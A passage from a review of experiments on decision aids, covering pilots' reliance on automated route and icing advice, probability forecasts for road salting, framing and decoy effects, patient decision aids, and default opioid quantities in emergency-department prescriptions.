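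Sketching a route made this question harder to miss. To draw the detour on the Portland flight, pilots had to zoom in on the point where the route turned south, which showed them how close the forecast storm was. Several then asked aloud what would happen if the storm moved. Pilots given a ready-made route usually looked at it on the national map, where the turn was a small detail. One of them accepted the route, noting that it gave him "a shorter flight plan and plenty of fuel at arrival".

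A ready-made plan can therefore lead pilots to stop looking for other options sooner, as on the Portland flight, or to search as much but think less about forecast error, as on the San Antonio flight. The second effect would be hard to detect by counting the routes each pilot tried.

Pilots who had to do the work themselves still made some bad decisions. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route to San Antonio did so without any suggestion. He picked one navigation point at a time to move away from the nearest storm, and never compared the finished route with a western one. Another sketching pilot flew east around the whole storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Some pilots used the forecast map to plan the start of the flight when they needed the current map.

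The pilots had little reason to fear blame, since no inquiry follows a simulated flight. Evidently, a recommendation can change decisions even when people face no penalty for not following it, by changing what they compare and check. On a real flight, fear of an inquiry might add to the effect.

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who help plan and monitor flights. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* considers the pilots and dispatchers together and concludes that the role given to the computer can strongly affect how well people catch its mistakes, which is often why designers keep a person in the loop. Repeating the experiment with dispatchers extends the evidence to a second profession but not to other storms,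 and the evidence of harm still comes mainly from one poor suggestion on one flight.

### Naming the problem or naming the response

The route planner either suggested a route or left the pilot to find one. A system can also give partial help by showing the pilot what is wrong but not how to respond.

Sarter and Schroeder tested in 2001 how two kinds of decision aid affected pilots' responses to icing. Ice can form on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, and the correct response depends on where it is. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice built up. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that also told pilots what to do.

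Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots with no aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The drop in performance was larger with the command display. Errors also had worse consequences when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

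Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, add that when pilots mistakenly followed the aid, the movement of the aircraft often contradicted it. A command display may make this mistake more likely because it removes the step of working out a response. With a status display, the pilot still has to decide what to do about ice on the tail, and may notice in the process that the aircraft is not behaving as if it has any.

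Manzey and colleagues also describe a similar result from Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's (2007) experiment on military-style command decisions. The experiment compared an aid that supplied information with three that supported the decision itself. Inaccurate advice made people less accurate than they were without help, and accuracy fell most when the aid recommended a specific best decision.

Manzey and colleagues expected to find the same pattern, but did not. They asked 56 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Some students had no aid. For the others, a computer diagnosed each fault, and in some versions it also listed the repairs or carried them out once the student approved. Students with an aid performed better and reported less workload. They also tended to check the system too little and to follow wrong diagnoses, but this did not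 depend on how much of the work the aid did. Students with the most automated aid had more trouble when they had to go back to working by hand.

An earlier experiment on a similar task pointed the other way. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the person vetoed them. Surprisingly, people spent more time checking the diagnosis with the second aid, even though it was more automated. But the veto came with a fixed period in which to decide, so people may have checked more because they had time set aside for it. Manzey and colleagues consider the result hard to interpret for this reason.

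The advantage of status displays is therefore less certain than the icing experiment alone suggests. The results may differ partly because a pilot on approach has to respond to ice quickly, while the students could open gauges and graphs to check a diagnosis before acting on it. If so, a command display would do the most harm when people have enough time to choose a response but too little to check the advice. When they don't even have time to choose, as with a collision warning, a command may be the only useful help.

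### Helicopter pilots with advice, constraints or a plain map

*Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommendation with a constraint-based display. Eight helicopter pilots each used every display in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. On each run, they had to reach three targets in order with limited fuel while avoiding circular areas of bad weather.

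The plain map showed the helicopter, the targets, the weather and the direct distances. The advisory display added a line for the shortest safe route. The constraint-based display instead left the pilot to choose a turning point. It shaded every point where the pilot could turn and still reach the target safely, and its ellipses showed how many kilometres each point would add to the trip.

Both aids could evaluate only routes with a single turn, and the researchers designed two situations to exploit this kind of limit. In one, the shortest route ran through a gap between two areas of weather and needed two turns, so neither aid could produce it. In the other, a new area of weather appeared on the map but was not included in the aids' calculations, and the recommended route went through it. Pilots met each situation once with each display, giving 16 decisions per display.

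| Best decisions | Plain map | Advisory display | Constraint-based display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two areas of weather | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Both situations together | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

All eight pilots found the gap with the plain map, but only two of them found it when the display also showed a recommended route. The advisory display contained everything on the plain map, so the recommendation made the pilots worse at using information they already had. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, even with such a small sample.

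When new weather made the advice visibly wrong, no pilot followed the recommended route into it. But four of the eight still went around the weather in the direction of that route, which was now the longer way. Friesen and colleagues suggest that pilots started from the recommended route and took the first workable route near it instead of planning again from scratch. The difference between displays in this situation did not pass the stricter threshold that the researchers used to allow for multiple tests.

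Most of these mistakes wasted distance without putting anyone in danger, but some led to risky judgments about fuel. Before each leg, pilots predicted whether they had enough fuel to finish it. Only seven pilots are counted here because another pilot's flying disturbed the simulation. When new weather appeared, three of the seven pilots with the advisory display said they had enough fuel and then ran out. One did so with the constraint-based display and none with the plain map. All three who ran out with the advisory display had taken the longer way round. These numbers are too small to be statistically reliable.

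On the course without new weather, the advisory display had the opposite effect. Pilots using it never overestimated how far their fuel would take them over the rest of the course, but they did so four times with the plain map and five times with the constraint-based display. The advice made pilots' fuel judgments safer when the planner's data included everything relevant, and possibly less safe when something was missing.

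The constraint-based display did not beat the plain map. Pilots liked the idea but said the display was hard to learn and took too much work, and some used only part of it. Pilots already made the best decision 14 times out of 16 with the plain map, which left little room for improvement. A constraint-based display might help more where the safe options are hard to see by eye, or after longer training. The experiment is evidence against showing a single route that may be flawed, but it gives little reason to prefer a constraint-based display to a good map.

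### Pilots preferred the advice

Pilots gave the advisory display the highest ratings overall, although Friesen and colleagues had expected them to prefer it in ordinary conditions and the constraint-based display when something unusual happened. They still rated it highest when new weather appeared, even though they knew its advice was then wrong, while ratings of the plain map tended to fall. Pilots also rated their awareness of the situation about as highly with the advisory display as with the others.

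They may not have known that it made their decisions worse. Most of those who missed the gap never realised there was a shorter route, although a few said in flight that they should have gone another way. A questionnaire cannot detect this, because people cannot report an option they did not notice.

Effort is another likely reason, because a helicopter is unstable and the pilot's hands are almost always on the controls. A route that appears at the press of a button is welcome, and even a wrong one gives the pilot something to modify. Friesen and colleagues also suspect that the wording of the questionnaire encouraged pilots to rate the other displays lower because the situation itself was difficult.

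The pilots in the airline experiment were enthusiastic about the route planner too. One said that in airline operations, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it." Smith and colleagues count such comments as support for the design as a whole. That is fair, since every plan that pilots chose on three of the four flights was acceptable, but whether people like a system is weak evidence of how they will decide when it is wrong.

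The preference for advice may also be more sensible than it looks. In Friesen and colleagues' study, every run included a situation that the planner could not handle. If such situations are rare in real flying, a pilot who likes the advisory display may be right that it usually helps.

### How often the advice is wrong

Researchers make decision aids fail on purpose in simulators because waiting for natural failures would take too long. This lets them measure how people respond to a failure, but they choose how many failures occur. Whether an aid does more good than harm depends on how often it fails in actual use, which they cannot learn from the simulator.

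*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that appears to be the one Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

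Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six. The aided students still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7, because the aid helped on the 88 events it got right.

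From these averages, the aid added about 13 correct responses for every 100 events it handled properly and removed about 52 for every 100 it got wrong. The gains and losses would cancel out if the aid failed on about 20 events in 100. In the experiment it failed on 12 in 100, so it increased correct responses overall.

This calculation assumes people would check the aid equally often whatever its failure rate. They probably would not, since Manzey and colleagues found in a second experiment that failures affected people's behaviour more strongly than a run of good performance did. The calculation also gives every error the same weight, although a wrong route between thunderstorms could do more harm than years of saved fuel would offset, while a missed gauge in a student experiment loses one point. An aid for decisions like choosing that route would have to fail far less often than one time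 in five to be worth having.

The students underrated the aid. It announced 94% of events and about 94% of its instructions were correct, but on average they estimated each figure at between 81% and 82%. Telling them the true figures might have led them to follow it even more. They lacked a way to know which instructions were wrong, or the habit of looking at the gauges to find out.

### Helping people catch bad advice

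Manzey and colleagues describe experiments by Bahner and her co-workers in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Most of them had not checked it properly, and only a minority of the people who checked all the relevant information followed it. People who had seen the aid fail during training were less inclined to accept its diagnoses unchecked. But a few people look at the contradicting evidence and either discount it or don't take it in, and an instruction to check would not help them.

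Skitka tested several simple remedies in a second experiment, in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Students made no fewer errors when they had a second crew member, were told that they must verify the aid's directives, or saw the word "Verify" added to each directive. Students whose training explained how people come to over-rely on such aids followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. The training did not help them notice events that the aid had missed.

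In McGuirl and Sarter's (2006) *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with an aid for detecting and handling ice. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others also saw a confidence figure for the aid that was updated during the flight. They had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it was not working, which suggests that they treated the advice as provisional.

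All the pilots in that experiment had the aid, so the results show that advice with a changing confidence figure is better than advice without one, but not whether either is better than no advice. The figure is useful only if it tends to be lower when the advice is wrong. The planner that sent pilots between two Texas storms treated the forecast as certain. If it had calculated its confidence on the same assumption, it would have shown a high figure for the eastern route.

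Smith and colleagues propose other remedies, which they did not test. The computer could warn the pilot when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or not suggest such routes at all. It could also show the best route on each side of a storm instead of a single suggestion, so that the pilot has to compare them and is more likely to ask which would be better if the forecast were wrong. However, they warn that pilots may then look only at the routes on the screen, and so overlook a better one or fail to notice that every route shown is poor.

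## Experiments on showing risks, trade-offs and sets of options

A planner that shows several routes instead of one also has to show how they differ. Suppose it offers three ways past a line of storms:

| Route | Delay | Chance of severe turbulence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 minutes | 4% |
| B | 15 minutes | 1% |
| C | 20 minutes | 2% |

Route C takes longer than B and is more dangerous, so a pilot who cares only about delay and turbulence has no reason to fly it. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates, here A and B.

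The choice between A and B depends on how much time the pilot would give up to reduce risk. B takes ten minutes longer and removes three percentage points of risk, so the two routes tie if one percentage point is worth 3.3 minutes. A pilot who would give up more time per point should take B, and otherwise A. This exchange rate has the same role as the ratio of error costs in the threshold formula. A pilot who sees only a recommendation of route B can't tell that it assumes a rate above 3.3 minutes per point.

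A single recommendation can hide options as well as exchange rates. Suppose we add a route D, with a 10-minute delay and a 3% chance of turbulence. No other route dominates it, so it belongs on the Pareto front. But a planner that converts risk into minutes at a fixed rate will never recommend it. A beats D if a percentage point of risk is worth less than 5 minutes, and B beats D if it is worth more than 2.5 minutes. Every rate meets at least one of those conditions. D could still be the best route for a pilot who has fuel for only 12 minutes of delay and wants the least risk within that limit.

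A pilot using such a table has to understand the figures and then decide how much each one matters. Kale (2025), in *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid*, argues that research on data displays mostly tests understanding. When researchers do study decisions, they usually use instructions and payments to set how much each outcome matters to participants. An exception is a study of bus arrival forecasts that first surveyed riders about their preferences to make the experiment's rewards realistic. Kale also points out that people can read a chart the same way and still choose differently, as when residents vote on how a city should spend its money. An experiment can therefore show that a display improves understanding without showing that it improves decisions.

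### Probabilities and advice on icy roads

Joslyn and LeClerc studied whether untrained people can use probabilities in weather forecasts (*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, 2012). LeClerc describes three experiments on this question in detail (*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, 2014).

Students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting therefore paid off whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in six, or about 17%. Players learned the actual temperature after each decision and earned real money for doing well, about $5 to $10 for the best possible play.

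In the first experiment, everyone saw a forecast of the overnight low. One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw the chance of freezing, one as a percentage and the other as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group instead saw advice from a computer aid, which recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more. The results below are for players who started with the more accurate forecasts.

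| Forecast | Expected loss per night, compared with best play | Salted when the chance was 10–16% | Failed to salt when the chance was 17–23% | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 30% | 51% | 2.14 |
| With advice | $293 | 22% | 51% | 2.21 |
| With a percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% | 2.58 |
| With days out of 100 | $205 | 21% | 54% | 2.82 |

The loss is the long-run cost of each player's decisions, so a reckless gamble that happened to succeed does not count as a good choice. Both groups shown probabilities did better than the group shown only a temperature. The evidence that probabilities work better than advice is weaker, because the "days out of 100" group's lead over the advice group was borderline statistically significant and the percentage group's lead could have been due to chance.

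Showing probabilities also had a drawback. When the chance of freezing was just high enough to justify salting, players who saw a percentage chose not to salt on 65% of nights, more than any other group. Players who described a cut-off for salting put it at 31% on average if they had seen percentages and at 27 days out of 100 if they had seen frequencies, both well above the correct 17%. Of the 155 players who saw a probability in either form, only two said they had compared the cost of salting with the penalty. Most players seem to have understood that 20% is a low chance without realising that it was high enough to justify salting.

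Over the full range of probabilities, the players' gains outweighed this mistake. With accurate forecasts, the two probability groups together salted on 77% of the nights that warranted it, compared with 70% for the other two groups. They also salted on 16% of the nights that did not warrant it, compared with 26% for the other two groups.

Players who followed the advice every time would have made no mistakes by the game's standard. But the advice group went against it on about half of the borderline nights when it recommended salting. One likely reason is that the roads often stayed above freezing after the aid recommended salting. If the chance of freezing is 20%, four out of five warnings will look like false alarms, even though salting was the right choice each time. The pilots who followed poor routes in a simulator had not seen the advice appear to fail repeatedly, which might have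 discouraged them from following it.

LeClerc expected players to take the advice more seriously if they understood it. In the second experiment, some players read how the aid calculated the 17% rule, and others read why following it would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation improved trust or reduced expected costs. Advice did reduce risk-taking on one measure. Players given advice without an explanation failed to salt on 43% of the borderline nights that warranted it, compared with 52% of those nights for players given only a temperature. The first experiment had found no difference on this measure.

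### Adding advice to a probability

The third experiment gave players both a probability and advice. Their decisions cost about $1,034 a night when they saw percentages and $1,054 when they saw frequencies, compared with $1,121 for players who saw only a temperature. LeClerc concludes that combining a probability with advice works best.

The experiment could not test this directly, because no group in it saw probabilities alone or advice alone. In a rough comparison across the three experiments, limited to nights with accurate forecasts, probabilities saved about $50 a night compared with a temperature alone, advice about $12, and the two together $67 to $87. But different people took part in each experiment, and the comparison covers different numbers of nights. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011), an earlier account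 of the research, reports that adding advice gave no improvement over probabilities alone.

Players given the combination still failed to salt on more than half of borderline nights. The failure rate was 60% with a percentage and advice and 51% with a frequency and advice, compared with 55% with neither. The savings came mainly from avoiding unnecessary salting.

### When the forecast gets worse

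The most persuasive evidence for showing probabilities comes from the nights with less accurate forecasts. LeClerc raised the average forecast error from about 3.3°F to 6.5°F without changing the forecast temperatures. The larger errors made freezing more likely when the forecast was a little above 32°F, so players should have salted more.

On a set of nights when salting was the right choice at either level of forecast error, players who saw probabilities salted 64% of the time with the better forecasts and 72% with the worse ones. Among players who didn't see probabilities, the rate fell from 63% to 58%. These players seem to have lost confidence in the forecast and responded by not salting, which was the riskier choice.

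This benefit depended on which forecasts players saw first. When the inaccurate ones came first, the format made no reliable difference, either then or after the forecasts improved. A new display may therefore do little for people who have already learned to distrust the forecaster.

In all three experiments, the researchers decided how much each outcome was worth. This let them identify the best decision with certainty, but the results only show how well students pursued an assigned goal. A real road manager might reasonably salt at a 10% chance of freezing to avoid injuries.

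### Five displays of ice

In *Cockpit Weather Information System Requirements for Flight Operations in Icing Conditions*, Vigeant-Langlois and Hansman (2000) tested status displays for icing. In an online experiment, 230 pilots faced four icing situations with each of five displays. They could continue, climb, descend, turn or abandon the flight. The simulated aircraft had ice protection equipment for 89 of the pilots and none for the other 141.

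All the displays included text reports, and four of them also had pictures. Two analysts rated each possible choice as good, acceptable or poor based on where the ice was, regardless of what the pilot could see. The table shows how often pilots made poor choices.

| Display | Aircraft with ice protection | Aircraft without |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 53% | 56% |
| Map and side view with severity, range 25 nautical miles | 29% | 44% |
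| Map and side view without severity, range 50 | 33% | 32% |
| Map only, with severity, range 50 | 26% | 32% |
| Map and side view with severity, range 50 | 9% | 22% |

The pictures helped overall, but they also influenced which escape routes the pilots considered. In one situation, the best response to freezing rain ahead was to climb above it. With the fullest display, 53% of pilots with ice protection climbed high enough. Without the side view, only 20% did, and about a third turned back or diverted to Philadelphia. Turning back was safe but gave up the flight, and pilots did it more often when the display did not show that they could fly over the rain. In another situation, pilots could escape by climbing or by turning left, and most of those with only the map turned left.

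A display can also make a risk look smaller by cutting off part of it. In a third situation, the aircraft was flying above a layer of icy cloud whose top rose further along the route. Staying above the cloud looked safe on the 25-mile display, and 82% of pilots with ice protection continued as planned. Their choices were poor in 96% of cases, compared with 84% for text alone. The same display gave the best results in a situation with scattered storms, where it led to good choices 91% of the time, so its usefulness depended on where the danger was.

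Vigeant-Langlois and Hansman conclude that showing the severity of ice matters less than showing its location accurately. This makes sense for aircraft without ice protection, which have to avoid all ice. It fits less well for pilots with ice protection, whose rate of poor choices fell from 33% to 9% when a full-range display also showed severity. In the scattered storms, 48% of these pilots chose poorly when they could see only whether ice was present, slightly more than with text. Vigeant-Langlois and Hansman suspect that they took the shortest route through the ice without knowing that it led through the worst part.

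In the freezing rain, 16% of pilots flying aircraft without ice protection climbed only to the upper edge of the ice, even though the fullest display showed ice there. They may have understood the display and accepted the risk. The analysts counted this choice as poor because their standard for these aircraft allowed almost no exposure to ice.

The pilots were volunteers with a particular interest in icing, and none of them had to fly the route they chose. They faced the same four situations five times, so some could have learned from earlier rounds, although the order of the displays varied. The experiment measured how closely decisions matched an expert standard and did not include a recommended route for comparison.

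### The wording of a risk

Two accurate displays of the same risk can lead to different choices. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked patients, students and doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*. Surgery carried an immediate risk of death but offered a better chance of living for five years. Some people read how many patients would survive, and others how many would die.

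| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Survive the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

When people saw survival figures, 18% chose radiation over surgery. When they saw the matching death figures, such as 10 deaths from surgery and none from radiation, 44% did. The wording led many people to avoid the immediate risk of surgery, and doctors were no less susceptible than patients.

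In a related effect, people choose differently between a sure outcome and a gamble depending on whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths. LeClerc recounts Kahneman and Tversky's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% preferred the certain option. When the same choice was described as 400 certain deaths or a one-third chance that nobody would die, only 22% did. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated this problem with 36 groups of participants and found the same effect at about half its original size.

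The road-salting game described the choice in terms of losses, because players chose between a certain cost and a possible larger loss. LeClerc suggests that this wording encouraged them to gamble. That is plausible, but none of the three experiments described the same choice in terms of gains, so they cannot show how much the wording contributed.

It is also unclear how much wording affects real medical decisions. Akl and colleagues (2011), in *Framing of health information messages*, reviewed studies of health messages and found that wording had little or no consistent effect on what people did. A patient deciding about surgery has time to ask questions and hear the figures put differently, while someone answering a questionnaire sees only one version. A display that gives both versions, such as "90 survive and 10 die", removes the need to pick one.

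### The list of options

Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical Decision Making in Situations That Offer Multiple Alternatives*, found that adding a similar option could make doctors less likely to choose any of the similar options. Family doctors in Ontario read about a patient with a painful arthritic hip who was due to see a surgeon. The description mentioned either one or two drugs that the patient had not yet tried. The share of doctors who prescribed a drug was 19 percentage points lower when there were two.

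More doctors sent the patient to a surgeon without trying another drug when the list of options included two drugs instead of one. A doctor who thought the first drug was worth trying could still have prescribed it, but Redelmeier and Shafir suggest that some doctors found it hard to choose between the two and so prescribed neither. They found similar shifts among specialists deciding about surgery on the arteries of the neck.

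More options don't always have this effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled 50 experiments on choice overload, the idea that people choose less readily or less happily from longer lists. The average effect was close to zero, although individual experiments found large effects in both directions. Most of the experiments involved consumer goods. The Ontario doctors faced a more specific problem, in which two options were similar and choosing a third let them avoid comparing those two.

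Adding an option can also change how people choose between the original ones. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) found that people split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 camera. When they added a $470 camera, 57% chose the $240 model and 22% chose the $170 model. This is called the compromise effect: an option becomes more attractive because it is in the middle. In *A Meta-Analysis of Extremeness Aversion*, Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha (2016) found the effect on average across earlier experiments, but its size varied with how researchers set up the choice.

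Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found a decoy effect, in which people became more likely to choose an option when the list also contained one that was clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rival. Route C could be such a decoy, because it has a longer delay and more turbulence than B, but less turbulence than A. Including C might therefore lead more pilots to choose B, even if nobody chooses C.

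Later attempts to find the decoy effect have often failed. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found it when they described products with numbers but generally not when people saw pictures of the options or tried them. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, found a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. These failures give less reason to dismiss the effect in trade-off displays than on supermarket shelves, because a table of delays and probabilities presents options as numbers, the form in which the effect has appeared most often.

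Either effect could lead pilots to take more risk or less. If the planner added a route with a 30-minute delay and a 0.5% chance of turbulence, B would become the middle option. If it added a direct route with no delay and an 8% chance of turbulence, A would be in the middle. A decoy with an 8-minute delay and a 5% chance could also favour A. Nobody has shown that pilots would respond in these ways, but a designer cannot assume that a list is neutral just because it contains no recommendation.

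Leaving out dominated options removes possible decoys and shortens the list, but it requires the planner to account for everything the pilot cares about. Route C might be the only one of the three that passes near an airport with a long runway, which would give a pilot with an engine problem a good reason to choose it. Kale notes that research on displays also tends to leave out the option of doing nothing, which can be wise when information is poor or acting too early is harmful. For the pilot, this could mean circling for ten minutes to see how the storms develop.

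### Patient decision aids

The largest body of trials on showing options comes from medicine. A patient decision aid is a booklet, video or website that describes the options for a treatment or test, gives their likely benefits and harms, and helps patients work out what matters to them without telling them what to choose. An aid for someone with an arthritic hip might show how often surgery relieves pain or leads to complications, and what to expect from exercise and drugs instead.

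The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) combined 209 trials with 107,698 participants. Most trials compared a decision aid with usual care. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on 100-point knowledge tests and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. These results show that ordinary patients can learn from displays of probabilities and trade-offs.

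People who used the aids were also about 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. If 40 out of 100 people would make such a choice under usual care, about 70 would with an aid. This result is the review's closest evidence of better decisions, because researchers judged each choice by what the patient wanted rather than by their own standard. A patient who most fears an operation and one who most fears years of pain can make different choices and both choose well.

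Measuring whether a choice matches a person's values is difficult, however, because researchers have to ask people what matters to them and then judge which option fits the answers. Some trials also count a choice as informed only if the person passes a knowledge test, so an aid can improve the result by teaching facts without changing anyone's decision. The review found no difference in regret between people who used an aid and people who received usual care. Regret may be a poor measure, since it also depends on whether the treatment worked, but without a difference in regret, the evidence that aids improve decisions depends heavily on how researchers define a match.

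The effect of decision aids on risk-taking varies with the decision. The 2017 edition of the review found that people who used them were about 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery, though the margin of error just reached no effect. The 2014 edition, which drew on fewer trials, had put the reduction at 21%. But in four small trials of people with diabetes, those who used an aid were about 65% more likely to start a new drug. Decision aids do not seem to make patients generally more cautious or bolder. Their effect may depend on whether patients had overestimated or underestimated how much a treatment could help them.

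Uptake alone also does not show whether decisions improved. If fewer people have hip surgery, some may have avoided an operation they would not have wanted, and others may have been put off one that would have helped. The trials provide strong evidence that patients learn more with a decision aid than with usual care. They provide weaker evidence on whether an aid is better than a firm recommendation from a doctor who knows the patient's priorities, because usual care ranges from clear advice to very little discussion.

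### Tools for exploring options

Decision aids present a ready-made list of options, but people often have to learn about the options as they search and decide when to stop. Quan and Chin (2026) tested an assistant for this process in two experiments with 54 people each, reported in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*.

Participants chose between two options after uncovering one fact at a time about each. They could write notes and have a language model summarise them. A "gist" summary gave the main point of the comparison, while a "verbatim" summary kept the details. Participants then received a question from the model about their priorities or what they still needed to know. The model made no recommendations and used only the participants' notes.

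People who used the assistant made more accurate decisions and felt more confident than people who received no feedback, particularly when useful facts appeared in no predictable order. Verbatim summaries encouraged people to explore more. Gist summaries helped them combine the evidence more efficiently and showed signs of reducing unnecessary searching. Because the comparison group received no feedback, the benefit might have come from the question about priorities as much as from the summaries. A pilot with a few minutes to divert might do better with the gist, while a patient with two weeks to decide about surgery would have time for the detail, but the experiments did not test either case.

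Other tools search for options that nobody has thought of yet. Kozlova, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Multichoice Modeling*, argue that analysts often study uncertainty carefully but consider only a few plans. In their example, a carmaker that needs batteries for electric vehicles has to decide whether to make or buy them, which chemistry to use, which suppliers to rely on and how much stock to hold. These choices affect one another, so the best supplier for one chemistry may be wrong for another, and there may be thousands of combinations.

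Kozlova and colleagues' method begins with a table of all the choices and the rules about which can be combined. A computer then draws many combinations at random, along with possible future conditions such as prices and demand, and calculates how each plan turns out. To compare complete plans, they suggest at least 100 simulations for each combination, multiplied by one more than the number of uncertain factors. With four uncertain factors, that is at least 500 simulations per combination. Eight independent yes-or-no choices give 256 combinations, so the computer would need at least 128,000 simulations in total.

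Analysts next find which choices account for most of the variation in results, so that they can compare the full range of outcomes for those choices instead of studying all 256 plans. Two plans may have almost the same average profit while one of them is much more likely to lose money. If the riskier plan has the slightly higher average, a program that searches only for the highest average would report that plan, and the manager might never learn about the safer one.

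Kozlova and colleagues apply the method to a manufacturing upgrade, company acquisitions and a mortgage, and find promising combinations that were not among the initial alternatives. These cases show that the method can uncover options, but not whether it helps managers understand the risks better or make better choices. A manager who receives dozens of nearly equal plans may face a harder version of the choice that led some Ontario doctors to prescribe neither drug.

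## Trials of default options in medicine

A doctor in an emergency department prescribes an opioid painkiller for a broken wrist. The order screen already lists the number of tablets as "10". If the doctor signs without changing the number, the patient goes home with ten tablets.

Unlike a recommendation, a default takes effect unless someone changes it. One hospital may recommend ten opioid tablets in its guidelines but leave the quantity blank on the prescription form, while another may have a form prefilled with "30" that nobody meant as advice. Either way, the doctor has to decide under uncertainty. Too many tablets raise the chance that the patient keeps taking opioids or that the leftovers reach someone else. A lower default reduces that risk but may leave more patients in pain.

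### Why people keep a default

The simplest explanation for why people keep the default is that doing so takes no effort. Another is that they take the default as advice. In four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults*, found that policymakers' choice of default can reveal their attitudes, and that people read the default as the recommended action. The default may also act as a reference point, so that changing it feels like giving something up. McLaughlin and Spiess use the same loss aversion to explain why people follow recommendations.

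These explanations lead to different predictions. If defaults work because changing them takes effort, the effect should disappear when people can change them with one click. If they work because people read them as advice, it should disappear when people know the default was set at random. If they work as reference points, the effect could remain in both cases.

Time pressure may also affect how well defaults work. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which presetting the desired option helped more when people had to decide quickly. When they had longer, the advantage was trivial or absent. An emergency doctor with a full waiting room is closer to the hurried situation.

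### Preset opioid quantities

Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018), in *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities*, studied 3,264 prescriptions for one common opioid at two Philadelphia emergency departments that changed their software. In the old system, doctors had to type the number of tablets. The new one offered 10 tablets first and 20 second, and doctors who searched the full drug database found a preset of 28.

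| Tablets prescribed | Change in share of prescriptions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | −5.0 |
| 10 | +22.8 |
| 11 to 19 | −13.3 |
| 20 | −6.7 |
| More than 20 | +2.3 |

The share of prescriptions for exactly ten tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%, but the average number of tablets did not change. Doctors had already been prescribing small quantities, and some who would have prescribed fewer than ten tablets moved up to the default, while others who would have prescribed more moved down to it. The other preset, 28 tablets, also had an effect, with its share of prescriptions for more than 20 tablets rising from 4% to half.

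Montoy and colleagues (2020) randomised the default number of tablets in opioid prescriptions at two California emergency departments. Every four weeks they changed the default to 5, 10, 15 or a blank box that the prescriber had to fill in, without telling the staff. Across 4,320 prescriptions by 104 clinicians, each extra tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the average prescription (Healio, *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices*, 2020).

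An effect of 0.19 could mean that clinicians accepted the preset on about one prescription in five and ignored it on the rest, or that every prescription shifted by about a fifth of the change in the preset. The Philadelphia figures seem to fit the first explanation better, since almost a quarter of prescriptions moved to exactly ten. If so, most prescribers' judgment about the right quantity may not have changed.

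The effect in California was also uneven. A default of 5 led to 1.8 fewer tablets than a default of 10 or 15, which suggests that lowering the default from 15 to 10 had little effect. Prescriptions had more tablets with a default of 10 than with a default of 12. But 12 was one hospital's ordinary setting before and after the experiment, so the researchers did not randomise that comparison, and it may partly reflect differences between the hospitals or the months.

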